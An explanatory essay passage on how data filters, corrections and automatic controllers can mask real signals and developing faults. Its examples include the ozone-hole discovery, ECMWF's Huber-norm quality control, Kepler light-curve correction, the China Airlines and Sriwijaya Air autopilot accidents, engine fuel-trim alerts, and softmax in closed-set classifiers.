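The best-known story about a filter hiding a discovery concerns the loss of ozone over Antarctica. In the popular version, a NASA satellite had been recording the loss for years, but the software threw the low values away, and NASA found them only after British scientists announced the loss in 1985. Time's *The Heat Is On* said that the computers dismissed any drop of 30% or more as suspicious. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a school textbook chapter from the Lawrence Hall of Science, teaches that NASA scientists told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and asks pupils what lesson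 those scientists might have learned.

The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped ozone from the Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978. Scientists measure the total ozone overhead in Dobson units (DU). The global average is about 300 DU, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick at ground-level pressure and 0 °C.

TOMS recorded ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the Earth, and an algorithm calculated how much ozone would account for it. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that such calculations are inherently unstable unless they start from typical profiles of ozone at each height. The 1984 algorithm used 21 standard profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 DU. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them.

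Both men worked on NASA's ozone data, and McPeters had already given an account of the episode decades earlier. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard a story that robust statistical methods had made NASA miss the discovery. He asked NASA about it and published McPeters's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters wrote that the software flagged totals below 180 DU as possible errors and never simply threw data away. He considered the flag reasonable because nobody had reliably measured totals that low before 1983. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and a small fraction were always bad.

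By the team's account, the flags worked as a warning. Data processing ran about nine months late, so the readings for October 1983 reached the software only in mid-1984 (June according to Bhartia and McPeters, July according to McPeters's earlier letter). The number of low-ozone flags suddenly rose. Bhartia and McPeters say that staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

The NASA team first suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life of one year, and then looked for measurements from the ground. The only Antarctic station whose data they had was at the South Pole, and it reported about 300 Dobson units of ozone where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's figures were wrong because its operators had taken the readings at the wrong wavelengths, an error first reported in print in 1986. The British station at Halley Bay had correct readings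 but did not send them to the international archive that NASA used.

New South Pole data in October 1984 agreed with the satellite measurements. In December the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference planned for the following August in Prague. The British paper, by Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, appeared in *Nature* in May 1985, before the conference. To map the hole, the NASA team had to extend the algorithm below its old range, so it created low-ozone profiles by extrapolating from those for 200 and 250 DU. Their shape was not quite right, but later maps with better profiles show the same basic pattern.

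The myth seems to have started on television, when the NASA scientist Richard Stolarski said in NOVA's *The Hole in the Sky* that the computers "were programmed to simply drop values that low". In a letter, McPeters traces the story to a colleague's answer on NOVA and adds that the colleague was not directly involved in processing ozone data at the time.

However, the correction comes from people with a stake in the matter. The conference summary supports their main claim, because the team submitted it about five months before the British paper appeared. The claim that staff noticed the flags within hours rests on their own recollection, and Farman remembered things differently. A reader's comment under Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017) quotes an interview in which Farman said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data "but no-one was looking at it". He thought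 someone should have set up a message reporting how much data the software had set aside each month, in effect an alarm on the rejection rate. He agreed that NASA had kept the data, and he dated NASA's knowledge of the problem to about January 1985, before his own paper appeared.

There had been earlier signs among the rejected readings. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting in 1978 where an earlier algorithm had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One kind of failure, an ozone value below a limit he remembers as 200 DU, occurred mostly over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour and left the matter unresolved. Those readings could have been errors, and Kleespies does not claim that they showed the hole, but their concentration over Antarctica was already informative.

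Poor communication also delayed the discovery. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values at Halley Bay. The centre handled balloon and rocket measurements, and there is no record that anyone forwarded the question to the satellite team in Maryland. That team had not yet processed the data, so it could not have answered at the time. Farman said on NOVA that he knew satellites "should be seeing this". The lack of a satellite report made his group's correct measurements look doubtful, which was one reason the group rechecked its old observations before publishing.

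Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often told the popular version himself, concludes that poor communication and isolated research groups slowed the discovery more than too much trust in algorithms. The evidence supports him about deletion. The flags did leave the algorithm without usable values over much of Antarctica, and its range reflected only the ozone levels found in earlier measurements. But the main delay after processing came from an independent check that gave wrong results that looked normal, much like the stuck sensor in the invented example.

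### Weather forecasts and the Huber norm

Weather centres compare readings with a forecast and reject those that differ too much. Each new forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines a forecast from a few hours earlier with the latest observations. The analysis uses the same kind of weighting as the invented example, applied to a vast number of values at once. If the earlier forecast misses a storm, a gate can reject the readings that reveal it, and the next forecast starts from an analysis without the storm.

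Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, describe how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) filtered observations. Until 2009, its gate was typically about five standard deviations, with the forecast's error and the observation's error combined as above. It usually rejected a surface pressure reading that differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hPa. (Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.) That limit was reasonable on most days, but near the centre of a deep storm the forecast can be wrong by more than 4 hPa. Readings that passed the gate went through a second check, which abruptly cut their weight from full to almost nothing if they were far enough from the forecast.

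The second check assumed that outliers were gross errors, unrelated to the weather. If that were true, very large differences from the forecast should be about as common as moderately large ones. Tavolato and Isaksen examined 18 months of differences and found that, for almost every type of instrument, the larger the difference, the rarer it was. They concluded that most outliers contain some information about the atmosphere. One exception was a batch of temperatures from Chinese aircraft in spring 2007, in which values above freezing were reported with a minus sign.

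This evidence is indirect because each difference combines observation error with forecast error, and the researchers had to assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve. If that assumption is wrong and the forecasts caused many of the large differences, the case for discarding the observations is even weaker.

Their replacement uses the Huber norm, named after the statistician Peter Huber. An estimator can find its answer by giving each candidate value a penalty for its distance from the prediction and from each measurement, and choosing the value with the smallest total. If all penalties are squared distances, the result is the weighted average from the invented example. The Huber norm changes the penalty for a measurement at distance x, counted in standard deviations of its error:

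penalty = x² if |x| ≤ c

penalty = 2c|x| − c² if |x| > c

The penalty grows linearly beyond the transition point c, so a measurement's influence on the estimate stops increasing with distance. The table shows this for the invented example, with a prediction of 300, the original standard deviations of 20 and 10, and c = 1.

| Measurements | No gate | Gate at 3 standard deviations | Huber norm |
|---|---|---|---|
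| One reading of 180 | 204 | 300 | 260 |
| One reading of 0 | 60 | 300 | 260 |
| Three readings of 180 | 189 | 300 | 189 |

A single outlier can move the estimate by at most 40, however extreme it is. Three readings that agree pull the estimate close enough to regain full weight, whereas the gate tests each one separately and rejects all three. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) describes the same behaviour in ECMWF's system, where outliers that support each other gain weight as the analysis moves towards them. But the method does not correct an overconfident prediction. If the prediction's standard deviation is 5, three readings of 180 move the estimate only to 292.5.

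ECMWF adopted the Huber norm on 8 September 2009 for most measurements from balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and land stations. Because outliers now had less influence, it widened the gate to about 15 standard deviations, which still rejects absurd readings such as a temperature of absolute zero. In a six-week comparison from late 2008, the gate's rejection rate fell from 0.58% to 0.19% for surface pressure readings from land stations, and from 4.05% to 0.77% for wind readings from drifting buoys.

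Tavolato and Isaksen then reran the analyses of two storms that struck Europe in December 1999 and compared the results with ERA-Interim, a reconstruction of past weather that used the old checks. For the second storm, Martin, ERA-Interim had rejected most pressure readings near the centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa, and so placed the storm too far east. A manual analysis found that all the French readings were correct. With the Huber norm, every station kept a weight of at least 16%, and the new analysis placed the storm farther west, in line with the readings, with a significantly lower central pressure.

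The gain was much smaller for Lothar, which had struck a day earlier. The lowest pressure reading was 962.4 hPa, but the minimum was 978.0 hPa in ERA-Interim and 976.9 hPa in the Huber version at the same resolution. A finer grid lowered the Huber version's minimum to 974.3 hPa. Most of the gap therefore had a cause other than the data filter, and part of it came from a grid too coarse to represent so small a storm.

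Mistakenly rejecting data can also affect forecasts a continent away. In June 2008, several centres produced exceptionally poor five-day forecasts for Europe. At ECMWF, Tavolato and Isaksen linked the failure mainly to the rejection of balloon and aircraft readings over North America that fell just outside the filter's limits. Including those readings drastically improved the forecast. The Huber version also gave deeper and more accurate analyses of Hurricanes Ike and Bill.

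The developers expected the new method to help most in these events. Over three ordinary months in 2008, it brought a small improvement in the northern hemisphere and made no difference in the southern. An average score would therefore give little reason to replace the old gate, even though it failed badly in some of the most important storms.

A wider gate can also admit readings that are consistently wrong. During tests, an isolated Antarctic station reported pressures with a nearly constant error of about 18 hPa, probably because the system had the wrong altitude for it. At first the gate rejected almost all its readings. Then the difference between the readings and the forecast shrank slightly, and a few passed. Each had little weight, but the station reported every hour and always erred in the same direction, so within a few cycles the forecast had moved about 8 hPa towards its readings.

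A separate program that corrects biased stations then started working. It took the distorted forecast as its reference and removed only 9 hPa of the station's error, so the analysis remained about 9 hPa too low. When the team extended the program's range, it removed 17 hPa and the distortion disappeared. Tavolato and Isaksen say they noticed the problem only because they had a second analysis run with the old checks for comparison.

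ECMWF did not extend the new method to satellite data at first, partly because cloud and rain distort some of the signals. *Fat Tail Probability Distributions for Variational Quality Control of All-Sky Radiances* argues that discarding cloud-affected readings wastes potentially valuable data, and names the Huber norm as one method that could help keep them.

### How Kepler's correction flattened real stars

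A filter can also keep every reading but subtract the interesting part of each. NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of about 156,000 stars every half hour to look for planets. A planet dims its star when it passes in front of it, but an Earth-sized planet dims a Sun-like star by only about one part in 10,000. Changes in the telescope's temperature, focus and pointing could hide such a small dip, so NASA's software tried to remove their effects from each star's light curve, the record of its brightness over time.

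Stumpe, Smith and colleagues (2012) explain in *Kepler Presearch Data Conditioning I* why the first version of the software removed some stars' real variation. For each star, it scaled and added together reference curves, such as the temperature of the detector electronics, to match the light curve as closely as possible, then subtracted the result. This method, known as least squares, minimises what remains, regardless of whether the instrument or the star caused the variation. With enough reference curves, some will resemble a star's own variation by chance, so the software subtracted that variation too, and many corrected light curves came out "overly flat and featureless".

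If a single reference curve happens to have a correlation of 0.6 with the star's real variation, subtracting the best fit removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance. Slow variation is especially vulnerable because a few slowly changing reference curves can imitate three broad waves much more easily than thirty narrow ones. The software processed three months of data at a time, and a star with dark spots that rotates once in 30 days produces only about three waves in that period.

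The first version also left instrumental trends in some light curves, besides removing too much from others. If a correction added too much noise, a safeguard rejected it and the software returned the light curve with those trends still in place. In one three-month period, this happened to 25,411 of 162,926 targets, or 15.6%.

NASA introduced a Bayesian replacement in 2011. *Kepler Presearch Data Conditioning II* (Smith et al., 2012) describes its fitting method. The software derives its reference curves from the half of the stars' light curves on each section of the detector that most resemble one another. For each star, it also measures how strongly the reference curves appear in stars of similar brightness and position. These measurements provide a prior, which is the expected range for the correction before the software considers the star's own data.

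Suppose the estimate from neighbouring stars is that 0.1 of a reference curve should be subtracted, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a least-squares fit to this star gives 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both errors follow a bell curve, the weighting formula for estimators gives the star's own fit a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, so the software subtracts 0.2 of the curve instead of 0.6. A strong prior protects the unusual signal here because it describes the instrument, which affects neighbouring stars in similar ways. In the invented example, the prediction described the quantity of interest, so too much confidence in it suppressed a real change.

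Stumpe and colleagues report that the new method prevents overfitting very well, but later work found that slow signals were still distorted or lost. According to *Testing the recovery of stellar rotation signals from Kepler light curves* (2015), the Bayesian version keeps signals with periods under 3 days but probably removes those over 20 days or shifts them to other frequencies. *Rotation, differential rotation, and gyrochronology of active Kepler stars* (2015) reports that the next version, which corrects fast and slow changes separately, also weakens the signals of slowly rotating stars. Gilliland and colleagues tested the losses by adding artificial signals to light curves before the correction. According to *A simple model to describe intrinsic stellar noise for exoplanet detection* (2016), the correction weakened signals with periods longer than a day, and small signals lost proportionally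 more than large ones.

These losses mattered little in the search for planets, because a transit lasts only hours, but they matter to astronomers who study how stars rotate. *Stellar activity and rotation of the planet host Kepler-17* (2019) therefore uses a different correction, designed to preserve the star's own variation. In *Long rotation period main-sequence stars from Kepler SAP light curves*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2019) searched the uncorrected data and found more than 1,000 ordinary stars with rotation periods longer than 30 days, 165 of them new. They rechecked the new ones with other methods of measuring brightness and confirmed most of the signals.

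Uncorrected data can also mislead. *On the multiscale behaviour of stellar activity and rotation* (2021) found a 46.6-day signal in the uncorrected light of the star Kepler-30 that was missing from the corrected version. The difference between the two versions also contained a 23.1-day signal. The telescope may have produced both signals, because their periods are close to a half and a quarter of the three months between the 90-degree turns Kepler made to keep its solar panels facing the Sun. Astronomers can investigate such cases because Kepler's light-curve files contain both versions, as *Robust, open-source removal of systematics in Kepler data* (2017) notes.

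## Automatic controllers that compensate for faults

Astronomers can go back to Kepler's uncorrected data because the software changed only a copy. A controller changes the process itself, so there is no record of the temperature the tank would have had without its thermostat. A leak shows up in the control effort, which an operator has little reason to check while the temperature is right.

### Why good control removes the evidence

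Suppose that each percentage point of heater output keeps the water 1 °C warmer than the room. In a room at 20 °C, an output of 40% holds the tank at 60 °C. A slowly growing leak of cold water takes away some of that warmth. Let y be the water's temperature above the room's, u the heater output in percentage points and d the warmth lost to the fault. Ignoring the time the water takes to heat up,

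y = u − d

A common design, integral control, changes the output at a rate proportional to the error:

du/dt = k(target − y)

The constant k sets how fast the controller reacts. If d is constant, the output rises for as long as the water is too cold. Each rise shrinks the error, which dies away to nothing, and the output settles at the target plus d. If d grows at a steady rate r, the output must grow at the same rate to keep up, which requires k times the error to equal r. The error therefore settles at r/k, and the output follows

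u = target + d − r/k

This matches the r/α result for a moving baseline. The temperature depends on how fast the fault is growing, not on how large it has become. The heater output contains almost all of d.

If the fault grows by one percentage point a day and k is 1 per hour, the error is 1/24 of a degree, too small to distinguish from noise in the tank's sensor.

| Day | Warmth lost to the fault | Heater output | Water temperature |
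|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 40% | 60 °C |
| 30 | 30 °C | 70% | 60 °C |
| 59 | 59 °C | 99% | 60 °C |
| 62 | 62 °C | 100% | 58 °C |
| 70 | 70 °C | 100% | 50 °C |

An alarm set to go off at 1.5 °C below target does not sound until the middle of day 62. By then the fault is removing 1.5 times as much heat as the heater supplied before the tank developed the fault, and the heater is at full power.

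The tank also becomes fragile before day 60. If a cold night lowers the room temperature by 5 °C, the heater needs five more percentage points. On day 0 it goes from 40% to 45% and nobody notices. On day 58 it has only two points in reserve, so the water cools by 3 °C, and an operator could easily blame the weather.

An alarm set to sound when heater output exceeds 50% would sound on day 10, but a 10 °C fall in room temperature would also trigger it without any fault. Monitoring control effort therefore requires a model of its normal level, which in this case predicts heater output from room temperature. The difference between the actual and predicted output measures the fault.

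With a simpler controller, more of the fault shows in the temperature. If the controller only adds nine points of output for each degree of error, a tenth of the fault remains as a lasting offset, and the 1.5 °C alarm sounds on day 15. Engineers use integral control largely to remove such offsets.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early control theorist, treated this as the essence of regulation. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he described a good regulator as one that blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to the variables it protects. Variety here means the number of states an observer can distinguish. If regulation is perfect, the protected variable has the same value whatever the disturbance, so someone watching only that variable learns nothing about the disturbance. Ashby also noted that a regulator driven by error cannot be perfect, because it needs some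 error to act on. In the tank, the remaining error is r/k. Ashby was describing successful regulation, which becomes a problem only when people rely on the protected variable for information about the disturbance.

### Autopilots that ran out of control

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people was cruising at about 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The thrust was then stronger on the left, which swung the nose to the right and tended to roll the aircraft the same way. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot could not use the rudder and could only turn the control wheel to the left, which moves the ailerons and spoilers, hinged surfaces on the wings. The captain applied no rudder before he lost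 control.

| Time | Control wheel, to the left | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

For 73 seconds the autopilot kept turning the wheel further while the bank changed by about a degree. At 22.9° the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled to the right, slowly at first, and 67 seconds later it had banked well past the angle at which a passenger jet can hold its height. It fell to about 9,500 feet before the captain regained control. Forces that peaked at about five times gravity tore off parts of the tail. Two people were seriously hurt, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco.

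Unlike the heater, the autopilot lost capacity as its task grew, because the aircraft was slowing down and the same control wheel angle produces less rolling force at a lower speed.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and cited over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The Board also concluded that the autopilot had effectively masked the approaching loss of control, but it made no recommendations. The engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days. Mechanics inspected it after the first and replaced several parts after the second, and it then ran normally on the ground.

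Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer turboprop, crashed in Michigan in January 1997, killing all 29 people on board. A thin layer of rough ice had formed on its wings and made it roll left, and the autopilot turned the control wheel right to compensate. When the bank passed 45°, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the pilots suddenly had control of an aircraft that was already close to stalling. US investigators put most of the blame on federal standards for flight in icing conditions. But they also concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel and acted on it, and they recommended a warning for when an aircraft banks further than its autopilot can command.

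In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011), David Woods and Matthieu Branlat call this pattern decompensation. The term comes from medicine, where a damaged heart can maintain circulation for a long time by working harder and then fail quickly. In the first phase of decompensation, automatic responses make up for a growing disturbance, so the symptoms are slight. In the second, the responses reach their limit and performance collapses. Woods and Branlat therefore argue that a supervisor should watch how hard the system is working to resist the disturbance, compared with the most it can do.

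Both accidents fit the description, as does the drone that flew its course almost perfectly with 10% of its propeller blades missing. Predicting when the second phase will begin also requires a figure for the remaining capacity, which was easy to state for the heater but changed with airspeed in the 747.

### Norman's argument for feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the China Airlines dive as evidence in a dispute over whether cockpits had become too automated. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which the Royal Society published in 1990, he argued that automation itself was not at fault. The problem, in his view, was that the equipment could take over the task but could not handle every abnormality, and that it gave the crew too little information about what it was doing.

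His best example is a report that a captain filed with NASA's voluntary safety reporting system. Soon after a three-engine jet levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer mentioned that the level in tank 3 was falling, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, the tanks were already about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding the wings level against the difference in weight.

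Norman asks readers to imagine two versions of the same flight. In one, the captain hands control to an autopilot, and in the other, to a first officer who flies by hand. Both arrangements are automatic from the captain's point of view. The autopilot makes corrections without reporting them, but a first officer making the same corrections would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would look into it.

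He supports this with a crash that involved no autopilot. In 1979, a commuter aircraft came down on approach to a Cape Cod airport after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no reply, which did not alarm him because the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever replied. When United Airlines had captains feign a subtle incapacity in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. These cases show that missing feedback can be dangerous without automation. They also weaken the imagined comparison, since a human colleague is better than a silent autopilot only if the crew talk to each other.

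In the fuel-leak case, the autopilot turned the pilots' own wheel, so the necessary information was in plain view. Norman considers that cue too subtle. When he took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the real incident. This was a single trial, and Norman said he planned a formal experiment.

His account wrongly groups the China Airlines flight with cases in which the crew were unaware of the developing problem. The NTSB found that the flight engineer had noticed the dead engine, told the captain and tried to restart it. The crew had feedback about the fault but did not notice how much of the autopilot's authority it was using up.

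Norman wrote that designers leave such feedback out because "the automation itself doesn't need it!" An autopilot that holds the wings level has met its specification, and reporting how much effort that takes doesn't improve anything the designer has to test. He thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for a particular case, such as a wheel that keeps turning further, but nobody would have written one for the next anomaly in some other system. He didn't think more alarms with fixed thresholds would help, because pilots already had too many unreliable ones. He wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the comments that members of a good crew exchange, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it.

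Bainbridge had wanted automatic systems to fail obviously six years earlier, whereas Norman wanted them to report better, which in a sense meant automating them further. Both proposals depend on a device that measures control effort, and the Boeing 737 was later fitted with one.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

An autothrottle controls engine power by moving the two thrust levers in the cockpit. On older 737s, the levers sometimes drifted apart, and the unequal thrust rolled the aircraft. In 1994, Boeing sent operators a procedure for dealing with this. The US Federal Aviation Administration judged the procedure insufficient in *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (2000), because a crew may not recognise a problem that develops slowly. It counted eight incidents in which pilots had reacted late. The aircraft banked more than 30° in six of these, and more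 than 40° in two of those six. The agency ordered a new autothrottle computer for every aircraft of these models.

The new computer included a cruise thrust split monitor. According to the Indonesian accident report quoted by Satcom Guru (2022), it disconnects the autothrottle when the engines' calculated thrust differs while the autopilot needs a large spoiler movement to control the roll. Norman had thought this kind of monitor easy to write. Spoiler position measures the autopilot's effort, and the difference in thrust helps distinguish a fault from an ordinary turn.

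On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air 737-500 with the monitor installed crashed into the Java Sea a few minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reproduces enough of the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, to reconstruct the accident in detail.

At 14:38:35 local time, as the aircraft climbed through about 7,800 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode that holds a selected rate of climb. That required less power, so the autothrottle began to pull the levers back. The left lever moved, but friction or binding somewhere in the mechanism held the right one in place, with its engine at about 92% of its rated speed. The autothrottle therefore pulled the left lever back further than normal to bring total thrust down to the required level. By 14:39:19 the left engine was at 81.5% and still slowing.

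As in the heater example, the autothrottle maintained the quantity it controlled, holding airspeed at about 238 knots until the autopilot disconnected. But compensating for the stuck lever created a second disturbance, a growing push to the left, which the autopilot then had to counter.

The crew had asked for a right turn to heading 075° to avoid bad weather, so the autopilot turned the wheel to the right. At 14:39:40 the wheel was 19° to the right and the aircraft was banked 15° to the right. The wings were level at 14:39:48, and at 14:39:59 the aircraft was banked 24° to the left with the wheel still at 19° to the right. The bank had changed by 39° in 19 seconds, and the autopilot had evidently reached its limit.

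At 14:40:03, with the bank at 37°, a spoken bank-angle warning sounded. Two seconds later a pilot used the trim switch, which disconnected the autopilot, and the wheel moved to the left, the wrong way, for four seconds. The autothrottle disconnected at 14:40:10. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives notes that the flight recorder stopped about 20 seconds after that.

KNKT calculated that the conditions for the split monitor had been met by 14:39:40, when the aircraft was still banked to the right, but the monitor acted 30 seconds later. The investigators concluded by elimination that the spoiler position input had probably caused the delay. They found no error in the monitor's code, and the same delay had occurred on an earlier flight with a different autothrottle computer. Most of the other inputs appeared sound. On both flights, the monitor acted only when someone turned the wheel beyond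 the autopilot's limit, which would have changed only the spoiler position input.

The monitor requires a spoiler deflection of at least 2.5° to act. The flight recorder did not store spoiler positions, but Boeing calculated that, assuming standard adjustment, the wheel's position at 14:39:40 corresponded to 3.7°. The computer was therefore probably receiving too low a figure. KNKT calls this possible but could not establish the cause, which might have been a badly adjusted sensor or a damaged linkage. If the spoiler reading is invalid, the logic assumes a large deflection and lets the monitor act, but the designers had not provided for a plausible reading that was wrong.

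The control effort was visible to the pilots, as in Norman's fuel leak, but its meaning was ambiguous. A wheel turned to the right can mean that the aircraft is turning right or that the autopilot is resisting a roll to the left. Normally the wheel returns to the centre once a turn is under way. The crew expected a right turn, and KNKT suggests that the deflected wheel confirmed their expectation. That belief would also explain the first reaction to the warning, since a pilot who thought the aircraft was banking too steeply to the right would turn the wheel to the left. The attitude display showed the true bank throughout, but cloud may have hidden the horizon outside.

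KNKT lists reduced monitoring by the crew among the contributing factors. Stored flight data showed that the levers had split on seven earlier occasions, and none of the pilots interviewed had noticed until some other sign appeared. Pilots who repeated the flight in simulators did not notice the levers either until they checked the engine instruments. The pilot flying on the day of the accident had recovered from a similar roll in the same aircraft on 15 March 2020, but nobody reported that event to the airline or wrote it in the maintenance log.

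### Sixty-five entries in the maintenance log

The log also showed that crews had reported 65 problems with the aircraft's autothrottle since 2013. TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) notes that an aircraft may fly without a working autothrottle because pilots can move the levers by hand. There were also 61 entries about differences between the two engines, 32 of which involved the autothrottle disconnecting. Eight entries indicated the actual fault: six recorded that the right lever responded slowly in descent, and two that it was hard to move.

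In almost half of the repair actions, engineers cleaned electrical connectors. They also replaced components, including the right engine, but the problem continued. They usually ran the computer's built-in test and closed the entry if it reported no fault. The result was accurate for the parts tested, since KNKT later found nothing wrong with the computer or the motor that drives the levers. The maintenance manual also called for an interactive test and an examination of the mechanism between the cockpit and the equipment bay, but the engineers did neither.

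A safety feature may have made the fault harder to recognise. The autothrottle moves each lever through a switch that opens when it meets strong resistance, so a pilot can override the system by holding the lever. Friction in the cable can open the same switch. The autothrottle then stops moving the lever until the resistance falls. This kind of fault can come and go without leaving a failed component that testing could detect.

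The pattern of repair and recurrence continued in the last weeks. Engineers replaced the autothrottle computer on 30 December 2020, cleaned the replacement after another report on 3 January, and cleaned a switch on 5 January after a further report. Flight data from 7 January, two days before the accident, again showed unequal thrust. Repeated defects become routine partly for organisational reasons, which the account of alarm suppression covers.

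After the accident, the FAA found several ways the split monitor could fail unnoticed and published them in three directives, all titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*. A broken wire to the flap sensor could disable the monitor, although this was highly unlikely to have happened on the Sriwijaya flight (FAA, 2021). A failed spoiler sensor could also disable it and would stay hidden until someone tested for it, so the FAA ordered repeated tests, the first within 250 flight hours or two months (FAA, 2022).

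Even when nothing was broken on a 737-300 or -400, normal tolerances in the adjustment of the flight controls could keep the spoilers from moving far enough to trigger the monitor (FAA, 2024). The FAA's directive required changes to the wiring and the removal of a device that limits the force on the ailerons. It took effect on 6 January 2025, 24 years after the directive that had ordered the monitor. When a monitor acts only in a rare emergency, nothing in ordinary flight shows that it has stopped working, so testing it matters as much as the logic it uses.

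### Alerts based on control effort

For new autopilots, the FAA's advisory circular 25.1329, rewritten in 2006, recommends an alert when the autopilot holds a sustained roll command. Such a command may mean that the autopilot is compensating for ice, a fuel imbalance or unequal thrust and is close to its limit. The circular describes an acceptable way to meet the certification rules, but manufacturers do not have to follow it. The guidance came too late for the Sriwijaya aircraft, which was built in 1994.

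The word "sustained" matters because an ordinary turn needs a wheel movement of only a few seconds, whereas an imbalance needs one for as long as it lasts. A hypothetical rule might sound an alert after the wheel has been more than 15° from centre for ten seconds. The China Airlines crew would have heard it by about 10:13:20, about 23 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit. If the Sriwijaya aircraft's wheel stayed near 19° between the published readings, its crew would have heard the alert by 14:39:50, when the wings were almost level and 13 seconds before the warning they did get. These figures come from hindsight, however. To choose a real limit, designers would need to know how often turbulence or a strong crosswind produces the same wheel movement on healthy aircraft.

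Car engines show that such an alert can work at very large scale. An engine computer measures the incoming air and calculates how much fuel to inject. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust shows whether the mixture was right, and the computer corrects the fuel. If a split hose lets in unmeasured air, the mixture has too little fuel, so the computer adds more. The engine may run normally, and the driver may notice nothing. As in the tank, the exhaust reading returns to its target, and the size of the leak appears only in the correction.

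The computer stores the lasting part of this correction as a percentage called the long-term fuel trim. Cars sold in the United States since the 1996 model year must have a standard self-diagnosis system, and California's rules require it to report a fault when the fuel correction reaches its limit. Manufacturers often set this limit at around 25%. When the correction exceeds it, usually on two drives in a row, the computer turns on a warning light and stores a code, such as P0171 for too little fuel. The code shows the direction of the correction but not its cause, which could be an air leak, a weak fuel pump or a dirty airflow sensor. A mechanic can narrow down the cause by reading the correction at different engine speeds, since a small air leak matters most when the engine is idling.

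Norman's explanation for missing feedback fits the history of this rule. The fuel controller worked without a warning light, and most drivers would not have asked for one. Regulators required it because they wanted to know about faults that raise emissions. The alert comes late, since a leak that needs a 15% correction does not trigger it, and it is tolerable partly because a false alarm means a visit to a garage.

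The correction is also measured against a fixed reference, the amount of fuel that the manufacturer's original calibration calls for, which does not change as the engine ages. A leak that raises the correction by half a percentage point a week therefore brings it to the 25% limit in just under a year. If the computer instead compared each week's correction with the previous week's, the leak would never stand out.

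## Classifiers that must choose a known category

The engine code P0171 reports a correction but not its cause. Many diagnostic programs also name the cause, choosing it from a list their designers wrote in advance. A closed-set classifier gives every input a label from its list, even if the input belongs to none of the categories. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) contrasts this with open-set recognition, in which a system must classify familiar inputs correctly and reject unfamiliar ones. According to *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026), many text classifiers still assume that every message fits a known category.

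A closed-set classifier gives an anomaly the label of a known category, often with high confidence, whereas a data filter that rejects the anomaly at least treats it as unusual. Whoever receives the classifier's result has no reason to look further.

### How softmax hides a poor fit

A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score for each label. Most then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

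p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(i) is the raw score of label i, and K is the number of labels. The probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the heated tank has a classifier with three labels, and two different sets of readings produce these scores:

| Label | Raw score, case A | Probability | Raw score, case B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid open | 2.0 | 72.8% | −8.0 | 72.8% |
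| Heater fault | 0.5 | 16.3% | −9.5 | 16.3% |
| Sensor fault | 0.1 | 10.9% | −9.9 | 10.9% |

Every score in case B is 10 lower, which may mean that the readings match none of the three faults. The probabilities are identical because they depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−10), which cancels. If cold water is leaking into the tank, "lid open, 73%" means only that an open lid explains the readings better than a heater or sensor fault.

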